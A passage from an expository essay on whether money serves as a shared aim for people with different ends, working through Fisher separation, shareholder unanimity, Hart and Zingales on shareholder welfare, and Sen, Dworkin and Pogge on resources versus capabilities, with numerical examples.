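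No ranking of positions by power can also cover every pair and predict what random agents will prefer. Tarsney proves this for three or more outcomes, and an example with four illustrates it. Suppose a company will send an employee to one of four cities. Under the first scheme, she may veto one city, and the other three then have an equal chance. Under the second, she may name a favourite, which gets a chance of 1/2, while each of the others gets 1/6. If she would be happy in three of the cities and miserable in the fourth, the veto guarantees a good posting, while the second scheme leaves a 1/6 chance of the bad one. If she would be happy in only one city, her chance of getting it is 1/3 with the veto and 1/2 under the second scheme. Neither scheme is therefore more powerful for agents in general, and someone choosing between them for her has to know how many of the cities she would be happy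 in.

Tarsney expects the thesis to be more informative about agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power. It may be relatively uninformative about agents in a world like the present one, where nobody can hope for that much power and seeking it brings great risks and rules out some attractive options, such as a quiet private life. Nearly all the people for whom trustees and governments act are in this second situation.

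### Why money suits people

The general arguments give a trustee who knows nothing about her beneficiaries some reason to keep choices open if she gives up nothing by doing so. They don't show that money is what keeps those choices open, or that it is worth what must be given up to get it. Gallow remarks that any ability is useful if having it requires no sacrifice, including the ability to dance the Macarena, and that the same goes for birthday candles. The right to decline therefore supports giving people candles as much as giving them cash.

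Money has a better claim than candles to be a shared objective because of what people are like and where they live. They get hungry, cold and ill, and most of their projects need materials or other people's work. In most places, sellers will supply these things for money without asking what they are for. Rawls's later argument also starts from a particular kind of being, a citizen who can revise their ends. The claim is much better supported for people than for all possible agents, but the support is empirical, and it is weaker where the ends are unusual or there is little to buy.

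Suppose a flood cuts off a town and leaves only the grocer open. The council has £20,000 for 200 households, and it decides to give each one £100 in cash rather than a £100 voucher for the grocer, because it thinks cash serves more ends. Until the road reopens, the two buy the same things, though a household can keep the cash for later. Fifteen households have no heating fuel, and nobody in town sells it, so more cash won't help them get it this week. The council could find this out by asking households what they need and whether anyone nearby will sell it to them. If it can bring in the fuel by boat for £3,000, it can still give every household £85 in cash, which will buy more kinds of things than a voucher as the other shops reopen.

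## Checking that more wealth makes a group agree

Cash helps a household only to the extent that somebody will sell it what it needs. Economists have concluded that if the owners of a company can buy whatever they want, whenever they want it, they will all want the company to be worth as much as possible, however much their tastes differ. This is the most exact form of the argument for pursuing a shared resource, because it has a proof that depends on conditions one can check.

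The reasoning goes back to the American economist Irving Fisher, who in *The Theory of Interest* (1930) imagined a man whose land suited farming, forestry or mining almost equally well. Farming would bring him $450 a year for ever. Forestry would bring nothing for two years, then $300, then $400, then $500 a year for ever. A mine would yield $2,000 in the first year and $200 less each year until it ran out. Fisher compared the three by *present value*, the sum today that would exchange for all the later payments at the going rate of interest. At 5 per cent, mining is worth about $9,110, farming $9,000 and forestry $8,820.

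Fisher showed that an owner who likes a steady income should mine the land rather than farm it, and lend out most of the early proceeds, including $1,544.50 in the first year. He can then spend $455.50 every year, $5.50 more than the farm would give him, and by the time the mine is empty he has $9,110 out on loan. An owner who preferred forestry's pattern of income could copy that too, and end up with $516 a year instead of the $500 from forestry. The owner can therefore choose how to use the land by present value alone and arrange his spending afterwards. Economists call this the *Fisher separation theorem*, and later extended it from a single landowner to companies with many shareholders.

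The ranking depends on the rate of interest. At 4 per cent, forestry is worth about $11,290, farming $11,250 and mining $9,450, which reverses the order at 5 per cent. Two owners with identical tastes would rank the three uses in opposite orders if one could borrow and lend at 4 per cent and the other at 5.

### Spending now or next year

Suppose Ada and Ben own equal shares of a boatyard and must choose between two projects. Project A would pay each of them £100,000 now, and Project B would pay each £121,000 in a year. Ada wants to sail this summer, and Ben won't start building his school until next year.

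If both can borrow and lend at 10 per cent, B is worth £121,000 ÷ 1.10, or £110,000, today. Ada can borrow that sum, sail, and repay the loan out of B. Ben can wait for his £121,000. If they chose A and he lent out his £100,000, he would have only £110,000 next year. Both therefore prefer B, and neither needs to know what the other wants the money for.

Now suppose that Ada's bank charges her 30 per cent, while savers still earn 10. She can raise only £121,000 ÷ 1.30, or about £93,000, against B, so she wants A. Ben still wants B, so they no longer agree. They would still agree if Ada could borrow at less than 21 per cent, because B would then be worth more than £100,000 to her.

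Most people want to spend some of their money now and some later. An owner who faces the same two rates and spends *x* this year will have 1.1 × (£100,000 − *x*) next year under A, and £121,000 − 1.3*x* under B. The two amounts are equal when *x* is £55,000, so owners who want to spend more than that this year prefer A, and those who want to spend less prefer B. The boatyard's manager therefore has to ask the owners about their plans, which the theorem seemed to make unnecessary.

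Fisher knew that his result needed a free loan market. Without one, he wrote, the owner might or might not choose the use with the highest present value. He described "land poor" people, such as a man whose whole capital is in young forests. If the man can't mortgage them, Fisher wrote, he has to starve or give up some of his holdings.

Ada may have a better option than voting for A. If she can sell her half of the boatyard to someone able to wait, it should fetch about £110,000. Or, if the boatyard can borrow at 10 per cent, it can raise £110,000 for each owner now and repay the loan out of B. The argument is therefore more reliable for a company whose shares trade freely than for a family firm or a trust whose beneficiaries can't sell their interests. A trustee whose beneficiaries are divided in this way should look for a cheaper loan before she gives up the better project.

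Access to loans is only one of the conditions. Hart and Zingales (2022) set out the full argument in *The New Corporate Governance* before criticising it. They assume that people can trade every kind of future payment, that no company is big enough to affect prices, and that no company harms anyone outside it. A change that makes a company more valuable then makes its owners richer without changing the price of anything they might buy, so they all vote for it. When companies do harm outsiders, the argument holds only if owners also don't mind how their company makes its money.

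### Payments that nobody trades

Economists call markets *complete* when people can buy or sell a payment for each circumstance that might arise, for example £1 next year if the summer is wet. Real markets offer only some of these payments. In *Shareholder Unanimity*, Zierhut and Hara (2025) survey fifty years of work on what a company's owners can still agree about when markets are incomplete. They start from the point that "maximise profit" is then no longer a clear instruction. Markets set prices only for the payments people trade and for combinations of those payments, so a plan that would pay out in a pattern these can't reproduce has no price until somebody trades it.

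Suppose a hotel-keeper and a farmer own shares in a company. Each share will pay £100 next year whatever the weather, and the only other thing they can trade is a bond that costs 90p and pays £1 next year. The company is considering a plan under which a share would pay £150 after a wet summer and £40 after a dry one. The hotel-keeper earns little in wet summers, so she would give 60p today for £1 after a wet summer and only 30p for £1 after a dry one. The farmer fears drought, so he would give 30p for the first and 60p for the second. Each pair of figures adds up to 90p, because either owner would otherwise buy or sell bonds until it did. They therefore agree that a share is worth £90 under the present plan. But under the new plan it would be worth £102 to her (150 × 0.60 + 40 × 0.30) and £69 to him (150 × 0.30 + 40 × 0.60). Neither has made a mistake, and there is no market price the board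 could use to settle the disagreement.

Trade would bring their figures together. Suppose an insurer starts buying and selling promises of £1 after a wet summer at 50p each. The hotel-keeper buys them until she is so well protected that another pound after a wet summer is worth only 50p to her. The farmer sells them until he values that pound at 50p too. A pound after a dry summer must then be worth 40p to both, and the new plan makes a share worth £91 to both, so they agree that it is slightly better than the old one. When people can combine assets they already trade to reproduce whatever a company might pay out, economists say that those assets *span* the company's plans.

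Spanning alone doesn't guarantee every kind of agreement. Owners may judge a plan before they trade, when the choice will still affect share prices, or afterwards. Under a strict test, they agree if no owner would prefer another plan. Under a looser test, they agree if no other plan, together with payments between the owners, could make all of them better off. Zierhut and Hara examine all four combinations of timing and test.

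| When the owners judge, and by which test | Conditions under which maximising value passes |
|---|---|
| After trading, strict test | Traded assets, including the company's own shares, span its plans |
| After trading, looser test | The same |
| Before trading, looser test | Other assets span its plans, and everyone in the economy already owns part of the company |
| Before trading, strict test | Other assets span its plans, and its choice of plan doesn't move market prices |

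Without spanning, owners who have finished trading can sometimes still pass the looser test by following a rule that the economist Jacques Drèze proposed. The company multiplies each owner's private valuation of a plan by the number of shares that person holds, and chooses the plan with the highest total. If the hotel-keeper has three shares and the farmer one, the weather plan gains her £36 and costs him £21, so she could pay him £25 and leave both better off. If they have two shares each, the plan gains her £24 and costs him £42, so the company should keep the old plan. Zierhut and Hara point out that the company is then maximising a weighted sum of personal opinions. The board has to find out what the owners think before it can apply the rule.

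Economists disagree about how much this matters in practice. Hart and Zingales think it does only minor damage to the case for maximising value, citing a result Hart published in 1979. If one investor in a large economy especially wants a rare pattern of payments, many similar investors will want it too, and they will bid up the share price until it fully reflects the advantage. Zierhut and Hara reply that the result depends on strong assumptions, including that each production plan leads to only one set of market prices. They also quote Hart's own warning that shareholders may all want the highest value and still disagree about which plan will achieve it. Their caution seems justified, because the hotel-keeper and the farmer could both sincerely tell the board to maximise value without settling what it should do about the weather plan. Hart and Zingales add that they know of no shareholders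 who have campaigned for a plan because of its unusual risks. But that is weak evidence of agreement, because an owner who dislikes a company's risks can usually sell the shares much more easily than campaign to change the plan.

### Owners who buy the cars

The theorem also assumes that the company's decisions don't change the prices its owners pay. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, mention a General Motors shareholder who also buys cars and may want low prices even if that reduces profit. Suppose a carmaker can add £20 million to its profit by charging £1,000 more per car. A shareholder with one share in every 100,000 gains £200 but loses £1,000 if she buys a car that year. She would break even if she owned one share in every 20,000. Shareholders who don't need a car will vote for the increase.

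Owners can also disagree about what the company should make. In *On Value Maximization and Alternative Objectives of the Firm*, Grossman and Stiglitz (1977) imagine a country with a single car manufacturer that must paint all its cars blue or all of them pink. More people prefer blue, so blue cars make the company more valuable. A shareholder who badly wants a pink car may still vote for pink, because if the company makes only blue cars, he can't buy a pink one however large his dividend. They separate a decision's effect on an owner's wealth from its effect on what is left for the owner to consume. In their stock-market model, the wealth effect dominates for founders about to sell most of their shares, so these founders agree on seeking the highest price. The wealth effect disappears for people who neither buy nor sell, who care about what their shares will bring them over the years. A board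 can therefore expect more agreement about market value among owners who are selling than among owners who intend to stay.

Owners of many companies may agree with one another and still not want any one company to maximise its own value. If an airline could gain £5 million by cutting fares but its rival would lose £8 million as a result, a fund with equal stakes in both would prefer that the airline not cut them. The owners might all agree on this, but passengers would pay higher fares. Hart and Zingales report one estimate that shared ownership raised American air fares by 3 to 7 per cent, and a later study that attributed the pattern to changes in the airlines' market shares.

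In their 2022 article, Hart and Zingales treat shareholders who are also customers as a minor exception because they know of no case in which such people pressed a company to cut its prices. They do note that workers whose pension funds hold shares have pushed companies to treat staff better. The conflict between shareholders' and customers' interests is probably small for a carmaker with a million scattered shareholders, but it is large for a village shop whose 200 customers own it in equal shares. If the shop raises its prices and pays the money back as dividends, the villagers who buy most there lose to those who buy least, and the group as a whole gains nothing because the dividends are its own money. A committee running that shop should set prices to cover its costs.

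### Friedman and the owner with a conscience

The economist Milton Friedman is usually cited for the view that companies should aim at profit. In a 1970 magazine article, which Hart and Zingales quote, he argued that an executive works for the owners and should run the business as they wish. He thought this would generally mean making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. He treats money as a stand-in for what the owners want, and the word "generally" allows for owners who want something else.

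Hart and Zingales accept that the executive works for the owners. But they observe that many people pay extra for an electric car or for fair-trade coffee, and ask why the same people would want the companies they own to ignore the harm they do. In their model a company chooses between a clean plan and a dirty plan, which earns more but does an amount of damage *d* to outsiders. Each owner gives that damage a weight *L*. An owner who ignores it has an *L* of 0, and one who minds a pound of damage to strangers as much as a pound of lost profit has an *L* of 1. An owner votes for the clean plan if

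clean profit > dirty profit − *L* × *d*.

Suppose the clean plan earns £100 million, while the dirty plan earns £110 million but causes £30 million of damage. Choosing the clean plan gives up £10 million to prevent £30 million of damage, so every owner with an *L* above 1/3 votes for it. If 60% of owners have an *L* of 1/2, the rest have an *L* of 0, and all hold equal stakes, the clean plan wins with 60% of the vote. A board that maximised market value would choose the dirty plan, against the wishes of most owners.

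If the damage is only £10 million, nobody votes clean, because that would take an *L* above 1. The same is true of charity, because a company that gives away £10 million of its owners' money does £10 million worth of good. The owners could do as much good by taking the money as a dividend and giving it away themselves, and those who don't want to give could keep their share. Charitable giving was Friedman's main example, and Hart and Zingales agree with him about it.

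The size of an owner's stake drops out of the formula because in the model people feel responsible for damage in proportion to their shares. Someone with 1 per cent of the company loses £100,000 by voting clean and counts £300,000 of the damage as hers. If she felt responsible for all £30 million, she would vote clean with an *L* as low as 1/300. Hart and Zingales chose the narrower assumption partly so that concern for others would not outweigh the profit motive in small shareholders. The number of clean votes their model predicts therefore depends heavily on a guess about how much of the damage people feel responsible for.

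### When owners can undo the damage

Making money is *separable* from doing good with it if the owners can achieve as much by spending the profit as the company could by forgoing it. Suppose the company in the example chooses the dirty plan, which earns £10 million more than the clean one, and its owners then pay to repair all the damage. They come out ahead if the repair costs less than that £10 million. If it costs £8 million, they have £102 million left, compared with £100 million under the clean plan. If it costs £25 million, they have £85 million left and would have done better to keep the company clean.

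Many kinds of harm fall on the wrong side of that line, and money can't reverse some of them. Hart and Zingales doubt that shareholders can always pay for a project that would undo the drilling of an oil well. They also note that Walmart shareholders worried about mass shootings could spend their dividends on campaigns for gun control, but that it might be more efficient for Walmart not to sell high-capacity ammunition magazines. People on either side of politics can raise this objection. Hart and Zingales's 2022 article adds the example of the American distributor of an abortion pill, whose shareholders might include opponents of abortion who would give up profit to reduce the pill's sales.

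Owners can fail to organise even a cheap repair. If cleaning up costs £8 million, each owner would rather the others paid. If the company pays instead, every owner bears the cost in proportion to their shares, including those who voted against it. Friedman called such a charge a tax on shareholders who want profit. Hart and Zingales answer that the dirty plan imposes a similar tax on shareholders who mind the damage, so neither plan is neutral.

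Friedman's defenders also say that preventing harm is the government's job, and that where governments do it, the owners can agree again. A tax of £30 million on the dirty plan would cut its profit to £80 million, so every owner would vote for the clean plan whatever their *L*. Hart and Zingales accept this, but they doubt that governments prevent harm well, especially when it crosses borders, as with climate change. They also think it would be hard to write a law requiring companies to treat workers with dignity.

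A competitor can also change the calculation. If the company loses most of its customers under the clean plan, and a dirty rival does £25 million of damage serving them, the vote prevents only £5 million of harm. Nobody with an *L* of 1 or less then has reason to give up £10 million for it. An owner may still refuse to do harm that somebody else would do anyway. Hart and Zingales raise this issue and leave it open.

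### Selling shares and voting them

Being able to sell her half of the boatyard could have solved Ada's problem, but easy sales can also produce a result that most owners would vote against. Suppose the £100 million company is going to choose the clean plan. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy all the shares at a price that values the company at £105 million, and says that once he has a majority he will force out the remaining shareholders at a price that values it at £102 million. A small shareholder knows her decision won't settle the outcome. If the bid succeeds, she does better by having sold at the higher price, and if it fails, she can buy her shares back for less than she got. She and the others sell, and the bidder switches to the dirty plan and makes £5 million. Nobody has a similar reason to buy a dirty company and clean it up, because they would pay £110 million for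 something that will earn £100 million.

Hart and Zingales call this tendency *amoral drift*. They say that American courts have since made such two-price offers very difficult, and that many companies have defences that in effect force a vote on any takeover. The drift also depends on owners feeling responsible only for what they personally decide. To support this, Hart and Zingales cite an experiment in which half the subjects preferred to avoid having to decide whether to share money. In another, between 10 and 25 per cent of households didn't answer the door after a warning that a fundraiser might call. These results show that people avoid being asked to be generous, which is only indirect evidence of how they treat their shares. Still, a board should be careful about taking a rush to sell as proof that its owners want money above all.

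### Keeping managers to what the owners want

A wider aim than profit makes it easier for managers to excuse poor results. If a company earns £100 million when it could have earned £110 million, the chief executive can say that he was protecting the environment, and the owners may be unable to tell whether he was doing that or wasting their money. Hart and Zingales call this a legitimate worry, but they doubt that a mission statement would solve it, because American courts rarely second-guess a board's business decisions and would find shareholder welfare much harder to measure than profit.

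Their own remedy is for owners to vote on particular questions. Once the owners have chosen the clean plan, the chief executive has a target of £100 million and can't use the environment to explain why he earned £90 million. A vote doesn't remove the problem, though, since the managers usually supply the figures. A manager who dislikes the clean plan can claim that it would earn only £85 million, which on the numbers above would raise the *L* needed for a clean vote from 1/3 to 5/6. Owners therefore need an independent estimate of the plan's earnings before they vote, as much as they need an audit afterwards.

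Voting is also a weaker result than Fisher's theorem, because a majority decides for the rest, while the theorem described what all the owners would choose. Hart and Zingales concede that maximising market value might be the best available compromise if the owners' social aims differ enough, but they don't think anyone has shown that it is.

The people who vote a company's shares are often investing other people's money. According to Hart and Zingales, households owned about 80 per cent of the shares in public companies when Friedman wrote. By 2017 households held 27 per cent, and institutions such as pension funds held 60 per cent. When people have to join a pension scheme, Hart and Zingales think a members' vote is the only workable way to learn what they want. Without a vote, the fund manager either considers only money or guesses what the members want, and may mistake his own opinions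 for theirs. People who can choose their fund can move to one whose voting policy they agree with.

### How shareholders have voted

In their 2022 article, Hart and Zingales give four examples from 2021 of shareholders supporting social or environmental proposals. At DuPont, 81 per cent of the vote backed a request for yearly figures on how much plastic the company released into the environment. At ExxonMobil, 64 per cent backed a report on whether its lobbying fitted the Paris climate goals. A request about political donations at Duke Energy won 52 per cent, and one about the human rights of workers at Wendy's suppliers won 95 per cent.

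These votes show that shareholders wanted to know about more than earnings, but not how much profit they would give up, because all four proposals were requests for information, which usually costs a large company little to provide. Even an investor who cares only about money might want to know about pollution that could lead to lawsuits. We also can't estimate how often such proposals fail from these four, since all of them passed.

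Private companies are a somewhat better test, since their owners can give up profit without asking other shareholders. Hart and Zingales cite one study in which privately held wine producers gave up profit to follow their owners' tastes, and another in which private companies curbed pollution more than listed ones. Both fit the idea that owners want more than money. But private and listed companies differ in other ways, so we can't conclude from the pollution figures alone that the owners' consciences made the difference.

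A board could learn more by including a price in its question. Hart and Zingales suggest asking investors whether they would accept lower returns to avoid, for example, selling tobacco to children. The company in the earlier example could ask its shareholders whether they would take a dividend of £1.00 a share instead of £1.10 to prevent £30 million of damage to other people. If most say no, the board can keep maximising profit with much better reason to think that shareholders want this.

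## Deciding what to count

A dividend of £1.10 a share is the same sum for every shareholder, but some can do more with it than others. Someone who uses a wheelchair and has to travel by taxi can make fewer journeys with it than someone who can take the bus. A company board can seldom do much about this, but a government or charity that sets out to help people with different ends has to decide whether to count the money those people have or what they can do with it.

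Money is the easiest thing to count, but income doesn't reflect every disadvantage. A woman may earn as much as her brother while the law forbids her to own a shop. Rawls's list of primary goods includes this disadvantage because it also covers rights. Neither measure accounts for people who need more than others to do the same things.

### The same income and different lives

Suppose Farah and George each have £20,000 a year and the same legal rights. Farah can't walk, and she has to spend £5,000 a year on equipment and transport to move about roughly as freely as George does. That leaves her £15,000 for everything else, while he has the full £20,000. If their town gives grants to people with less than £17,000 a year, she won't qualify. The town could correct this by subtracting those costs from her income before comparing it with the limit.

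Sen (1979) objected in *Equality of What?* that Rawls's principle for sharing out income gives a disabled person neither more nor less on account of the disability. Rawls had defended setting such cases aside because the pity and anxiety they arouse can distract our moral judgement. Sen answered that leaving them out for fear of making a mistake may guarantee the opposite mistake. He also argued that the problem extends beyond a few hard cases, because people's needs vary with their health, the climate, their working conditions and even their body size. A large person, for example, needs more food and cloth than a small one. Sen found an element of "fetishism" in Rawls's approach, because it treats goods themselves as the advantage and ignores what they do for the people who have them.

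One could try to meet the objection by counting satisfaction instead. Suppose £40,000 a year is to be divided between Farah and George, and Farah gets half as much satisfaction as George from any given income. For simplicity, let her satisfaction be the square root of her income, and his be twice the square root of his. How the money should be divided then depends greatly on the aim chosen.

| Aim | Farah | George |
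|---|---|---|
| Largest total satisfaction | £8,000 | £32,000 |
| Equal satisfaction | £32,000 | £8,000 |
| Equal income | £20,000 | £20,000 |
| Equal income after the cost of moving about | £22,500 | £17,500 |

Farah already gets less satisfaction than George from the same income, and aiming at the largest total satisfaction would also give her less money, because at equal incomes another pound adds twice as much to his satisfaction as to hers. Aiming at equal satisfaction would help her, but only because she is unhappy. Sen illustrated this problem with a disabled man who has a jolly disposition. If Farah were cheerful enough to get as much satisfaction as George from every income, both aims would give them £20,000 each, even though she would still have to pay £5,000 to get about.

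Sen concluded that measures of goods and measures of satisfaction both leave out what he called basic capabilities. A *capability* is what a person is really able to do or be, given their resources and circumstances. His examples were moving about, getting enough nourishment, having clothes and shelter, and taking part in the life of the community. In *Can the Capability Approach Be Justified?*, the philosopher Thomas Pogge reports a later example of Sen's that shows the difference between having an ability and using it. A rich man who fasts may be as badly nourished as a poor man who can't afford to eat, but only the rich man is able to eat.

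People with very different ends can accept a short list of this kind, because Clara needs food and mobility to reach the religious community as much as Ada needs them to reach the harbour. Longer lists are harder to agree on. What people need to join in social life also differs from place to place. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* notes that Sen often cites Adam Smith on how a country's wealth and customs affect which goods people regard as necessities. A capability measure can also overlook people. If the town's list covers only food and mobility, a deaf resident who needs an interpreter gets nothing until someone thinks to add communication.

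### Putting a figure on the extra cost

Farah's £5,000 would be hard to work out in practice. Adding up her receipts gives too low a figure if she goes without things she can't afford. If she takes £2,000 worth of taxis and otherwise stays at home, her receipts will show an extra cost of £2,000, although she would have to spend another £3,000 to move about as freely as George.

Economists can instead compare what households can afford. They list things that nearly everyone wants and that cost money, such as keeping the home warm, replacing a broken fridge and paying an unexpected bill, and give each household a point for each one it can afford. Suppose a survey finds that another £2,500 a year raises a household's score by one point on average, and that households with a disabled member score two points lower than others on the same income. The households with a disabled member would then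 need another £5,000 a year to reach the same standard of living. More generally, if the score rises by *b* for each extra pound and disability lowers it by *c*, the extra cost of disability is *c*/*b*.

The result depends on choosing items that disabled and non-disabled people want equally. If the list includes a walking holiday, the calculation will put a price on something that some households wouldn't buy at any income. The figure is also an average. If half of all disabled people have extra costs of £1,000 and the other half £9,000, a flat grant of the £5,000 average leaves half of them £4,000 short. A government could pay a basic grant and let people with higher costs apply for more, though they would have to prove what they need.

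### Equal tokens and an auction

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed in 1981 that we should judge people's shares by what other people would give up to have them. He imagined shipwrecked people dividing an island that nobody owns. Each gets the same number of clamshells, which are useless except as tokens for bidding. An auctioneer offers everything on the island in lots, and anyone may ask him to divide a lot further. He suggests prices, and the castaways tell him what they would buy. He raises the price of anything that too many people want and lowers the price of anything left over. The auction ends when everything has a buyer and nobody wants to run it again.

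Suppose three castaways have 100 shells each, and the island has 20 sacks of rice and 10 coils of rope. Two of them want only rice, and the third wants only rope. Rice sells for 10 shells a sack, so the first two get 10 sacks each. Rope sells for 10 shells a coil, so the third gets all 10 coils. None of them would swap what they bought for what another bought.

Under Dworkin's *envy test*, people have equal shares of resources if nobody prefers another person's bundle to their own. According to lecture notes from Pomona College, the auction passes this test because anyone who preferred someone else's bundle would have bid for it. They could have afforded it, since nobody had more than 100 shells to spend. People with different ends could accept the procedure because they start with equal numbers of shells and the auctioneer never asks what they want things for.

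Equal shares in this sense may satisfy people very unequally. If one of the rice-eaters comes to want rope instead, the price of rope doubles to 20 shells, and the two people who want it get five coils each. The remaining rice-eater gets all 20 sacks at 5 shells each. In Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality*, one person's apartment in Manhattan might count as equal in value to another person's farm. More than one set of prices may also pass the envy test. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2018) describes two men, Bob and John, who wouldn't trade bundles under either of two price lists. The auctioneer can't use the test to choose between the lists, although the choice makes a big difference to how satisfied each man is.

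### Insuring against handicap

Farah might be content with her goods after the auction and still prefer George's goods together with his ability to walk. Dworkin, unlike Rawls, counted people's physical and mental abilities among their resources, so on his view she doesn't yet have an equal share. But no auctioneer can transfer the ability to walk. Auctioning the right to people's labour would also create a problem, which Dworkin called the slavery of the talented. Someone who could grow a great many vegetables would have to spend most of her shells outbidding others for her own time, and could then hardly afford to spend it writing poetry.

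Dworkin turned instead to insurance. If a woman chooses not to insure her house against fire and it burns down, her loss is partly the result of a gamble she took. Dworkin called this *option luck*. *Brute luck* affects people who never had such a choice. Insurance turns brute luck into option luck, but as Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2017) points out, there is no sensible market for insurance against things that have already happened. An insurer would charge a person born blind more for a policy against blindness than her care would cost.

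So Dworkin asked how much insurance people would have bought if they had equal tokens and knew how common each handicap was, but not who would have it. Suppose one person in 100 has Farah's condition, and insurers charge only what they expect to pay out. Cover of £5,000 a year then costs £50 a year. If the average person would have bought it, a town of 1,000 people can collect £50 from everyone and pay £5,000 to each of the ten who have the condition. Cover of £50,000 a year would cost £500 a year, and most people would probably rather keep the money.

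Pogge notes that Dworkin's view is close to Sen's, because both use money and other social resources to compensate for differences between people's bodies. They differ in how they set the amount. If the average buyer would have stopped at £3,000 of cover, Farah will get £2,000 less than she needs to move about as freely as George. Dworkin could reply that she might have been in George's position, and would then have thought the extra cover too expensive. That seems a reasonable way to limit what taxpayers owe, but it doesn't reliably show how much she needs.

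Insurance could also cover people with little earning power, though their claims would be much harder to check. An official may know that a man produces $20 worth of goods an hour but, as Pogge observes, can't easily tell whether the most he could produce, perhaps in a different job, is $40 or $100. The man also has a reason to hide a talent if he would lose his payment by revealing it.

### Tastes that cost a lot

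Some people need more money than others to be equally satisfied because they have expensive tastes. In Sen's example, a man has to be "deluged in champagne and buried in caviar" to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer. Anyone aiming at equal satisfaction would have to give him more income. Rawls would give him nothing extra, because he expects citizens to adjust their tastes to their income. The man also gets nothing extra in Dworkin's auction, where he has to outbid the others who want champagne.

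The philosophers Richard Arneson and G. A. Cohen replied in 1989 that some expensive tastes are bad luck. Cohen imagined Fred, who loves fishing, and Paul, who loves photography and hates fishing. Photography costs more than fishing, so Paul gets less enjoyment from the same income, even though he never chose his tastes. Arneson proposed giving people equal opportunities for welfare. Someone who never had as good a chance of a satisfying life as everyone else would have a claim to more money, but someone who had that chance and then deliberately acquired a taste for champagne would not.

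Dworkin thought it mattered whether people regret their tastes. A craving that someone wants to be rid of is something like a handicap, but Paul is presumably glad that he loves photography, and it would be odd for him to call it a misfortune. Cohen answered that Paul can be glad of the taste and still regret that it is expensive. The castaway example gives this answer some support. A woman who loves rope gets ten coils if nobody else wants any and five if one other person does, though her own taste hasn't changed. But her rope costs more because someone else goes without each coil she takes, and Dworkin could fairly ask why that person should make up her loss.

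I doubt anyone can settle this by deciding whether tastes are chosen, since most are partly chosen and hardly anybody can prove which part. An institution can sometimes help without settling the question.

Suppose a school has £6,000 a year to help 20 pupils hire instruments. Most instruments cost £250 to hire, but a cello costs £700. If each pupil gets £300, a girl who has fallen in love with the cello is £400 short, while each of the others has £50 to spare. If the school instead pays the full cost of each pupil's hire, it can afford two cellists, which brings the total to £5,900. A third would raise the total to £6,350, and the school would have to make the cellists share or ask their families to pay part of the cost. The school can cover an expensive taste while few pupils have it, but it can't promise to pay for any instrument a pupil comes to love.

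### The meal and the monument

How badly someone wants a thing may also be a poor guide to what other people owe him. In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) imagined a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man wants the monument more than good food, but it doesn't follow that he has as strong a claim to other people's help with building it as with getting enough to eat. Most of us would blame his neighbours if they had plenty and let him starve, but not if they declined to pay for the monument.

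Scanlon called a standard for comparing people's claims subjective if it rests only on their own preferences, and objective otherwise. He thought we seem to use objective standards when we judge how urgent a claim is, but he found the reasons for doing so inconclusive and possibly circular. The reasoning would be circular, for example, if we said that food is urgent because it matters so much to well-being, and then defined well-being by whether people have things like food.

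Sen agreed that satisfaction can't be the whole measure, but thought that Scanlon had drawn the contrast too sharply. We can ask both whether a person is hungry, cold or oppressed and whether he is happy. This seems right, and the cheerful disabled man and the monument-builder show why both questions are useful. Someone who has learned to want very little may need a good deal of help, and having an enormous desire may not give a person any claim to help with it.

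Suppose a relief committee decides that it owes the monument-builder a decent diet, which costs £40 a week. If it pays him in cash, he may spend the money on stone. The committee can still base the amount on the price of food, so that he doesn't get more because of his devotion to the monument, and let him decide how to spend it. This treats him as an adult with ends of his own. But if he then goes hungry, the committee will find it hard to refuse him more help. If he has children, they may go hungry too, which gives the committee a much better reason to provide meals instead of cash.

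How strongly people want something seems a better guide when nobody has an urgent need. If a sailing club has £500 left at the end of the year, the treasurer can reasonably ask which members most want a new kettle and which most want a party, since no member is owed either.

### Resources or abilities

Pogge defends measuring what people have rather than what they are able to do. He argues that someone who counts resources carefully can already allow for many of the differences Sen pointed out. A worker whose best option is selling fast food in Alaska for $910 a month is worse off than one who sells it in San Diego for $900, because her coat and heating cost more than the extra $10. We can subtract those costs, since anybody who took the job would have them. We can also take into account that a pregnant woman's food must meet the needs of two. And if a traffic system that benefits everyone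 injures a child, society owes her whatever treatment can reasonably restore her health.

Pogge holds that justice does not require compensation for natural differences between people that society did nothing to cause. On his view, a fair society divides resources according to the standard needs of human beings. If Farah lost the use of her legs in a childhood road accident, she has a claim in justice to compensation. If she was born unable to walk, she has a claim in justice only so far as the town's own arrangements, such as steps and unsuitable buses, treat her worse than other people. Pogge adds that her fellow citizens may still have strong duties of humanity or solidarity to help her.

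Farah may object that it isn't her fault that she needs more. Pogge imagines people in George's position replying that it isn't their fault that they need less, and asking why they should have to pay. Each complaint assumes a view about what we ought to count, so neither can settle that question.

Much of Pogge's case concerns what a public rule requires. An official can check Farah's income against her tax records. To share out resources by capability, people would have to agree on which abilities matter, how to measure them, how to weigh them against each other, and how much each natural gift or weakness contributes. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum has done the most to draw up a list, which includes being able to take part in political choices, have opportunities for sexual satisfaction and feel justified anger. Pogge calls the list thoughtful but doubts that any bureaucracy could use it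 to adjust everyone's income fairly. He also complains that writers on capabilities rarely say who should pay. For example, if people with a fast metabolism are entitled to extra food, perhaps people with a slow one should pay extra tax.

Counting resources is also supposed to leave people responsible for their ends. An official who has given Ada and Ben fair shares doesn't have to give more to whichever of them picks the more expensive plan. This is a good argument against counting satisfaction, but a weak one against counting capabilities, because, as Pogge himself points out, a person doesn't have fewer capabilities just because she has chosen more ambitious ends.

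Pogge's most distinctive objection is that claimants would have to say their natural gifts are worse than other people's on the whole. Farah can't show that she deserves more than George just by pointing to her legs, because he may have a poor memory or a weak heart. Pogge imagines a government bureau sending letters that begin "Dear Naturally Disfavored", and notes that many disability groups reject that sort of label.

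Defenders of capabilities have replied that Pogge relies on the idea himself. In one of his examples, a city's traffic signals are visible but make no sound, and he suggests that the city might make up for this by giving blind people free guide dogs. The signals are the same for everybody, so we can see that they serve blind people worse only by asking what a blind person is able to do at the crossing, which is a question about capabilities. That question also suggests adding a sound to the signals, which requires no letters or applications.

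A list of capabilities also does not always require ranking people overall. Nussbaum wants a society to guarantee each ability on her list up to a threshold. An official does not need to weigh Farah's mobility against George's memory to find out whether she can get into the polling station. This answers the objection about stigma fairly well for needs that a ramp or a sound can meet, but less well for payments that people must claim individually. The official still has to decide where to set the threshold and who will pay.

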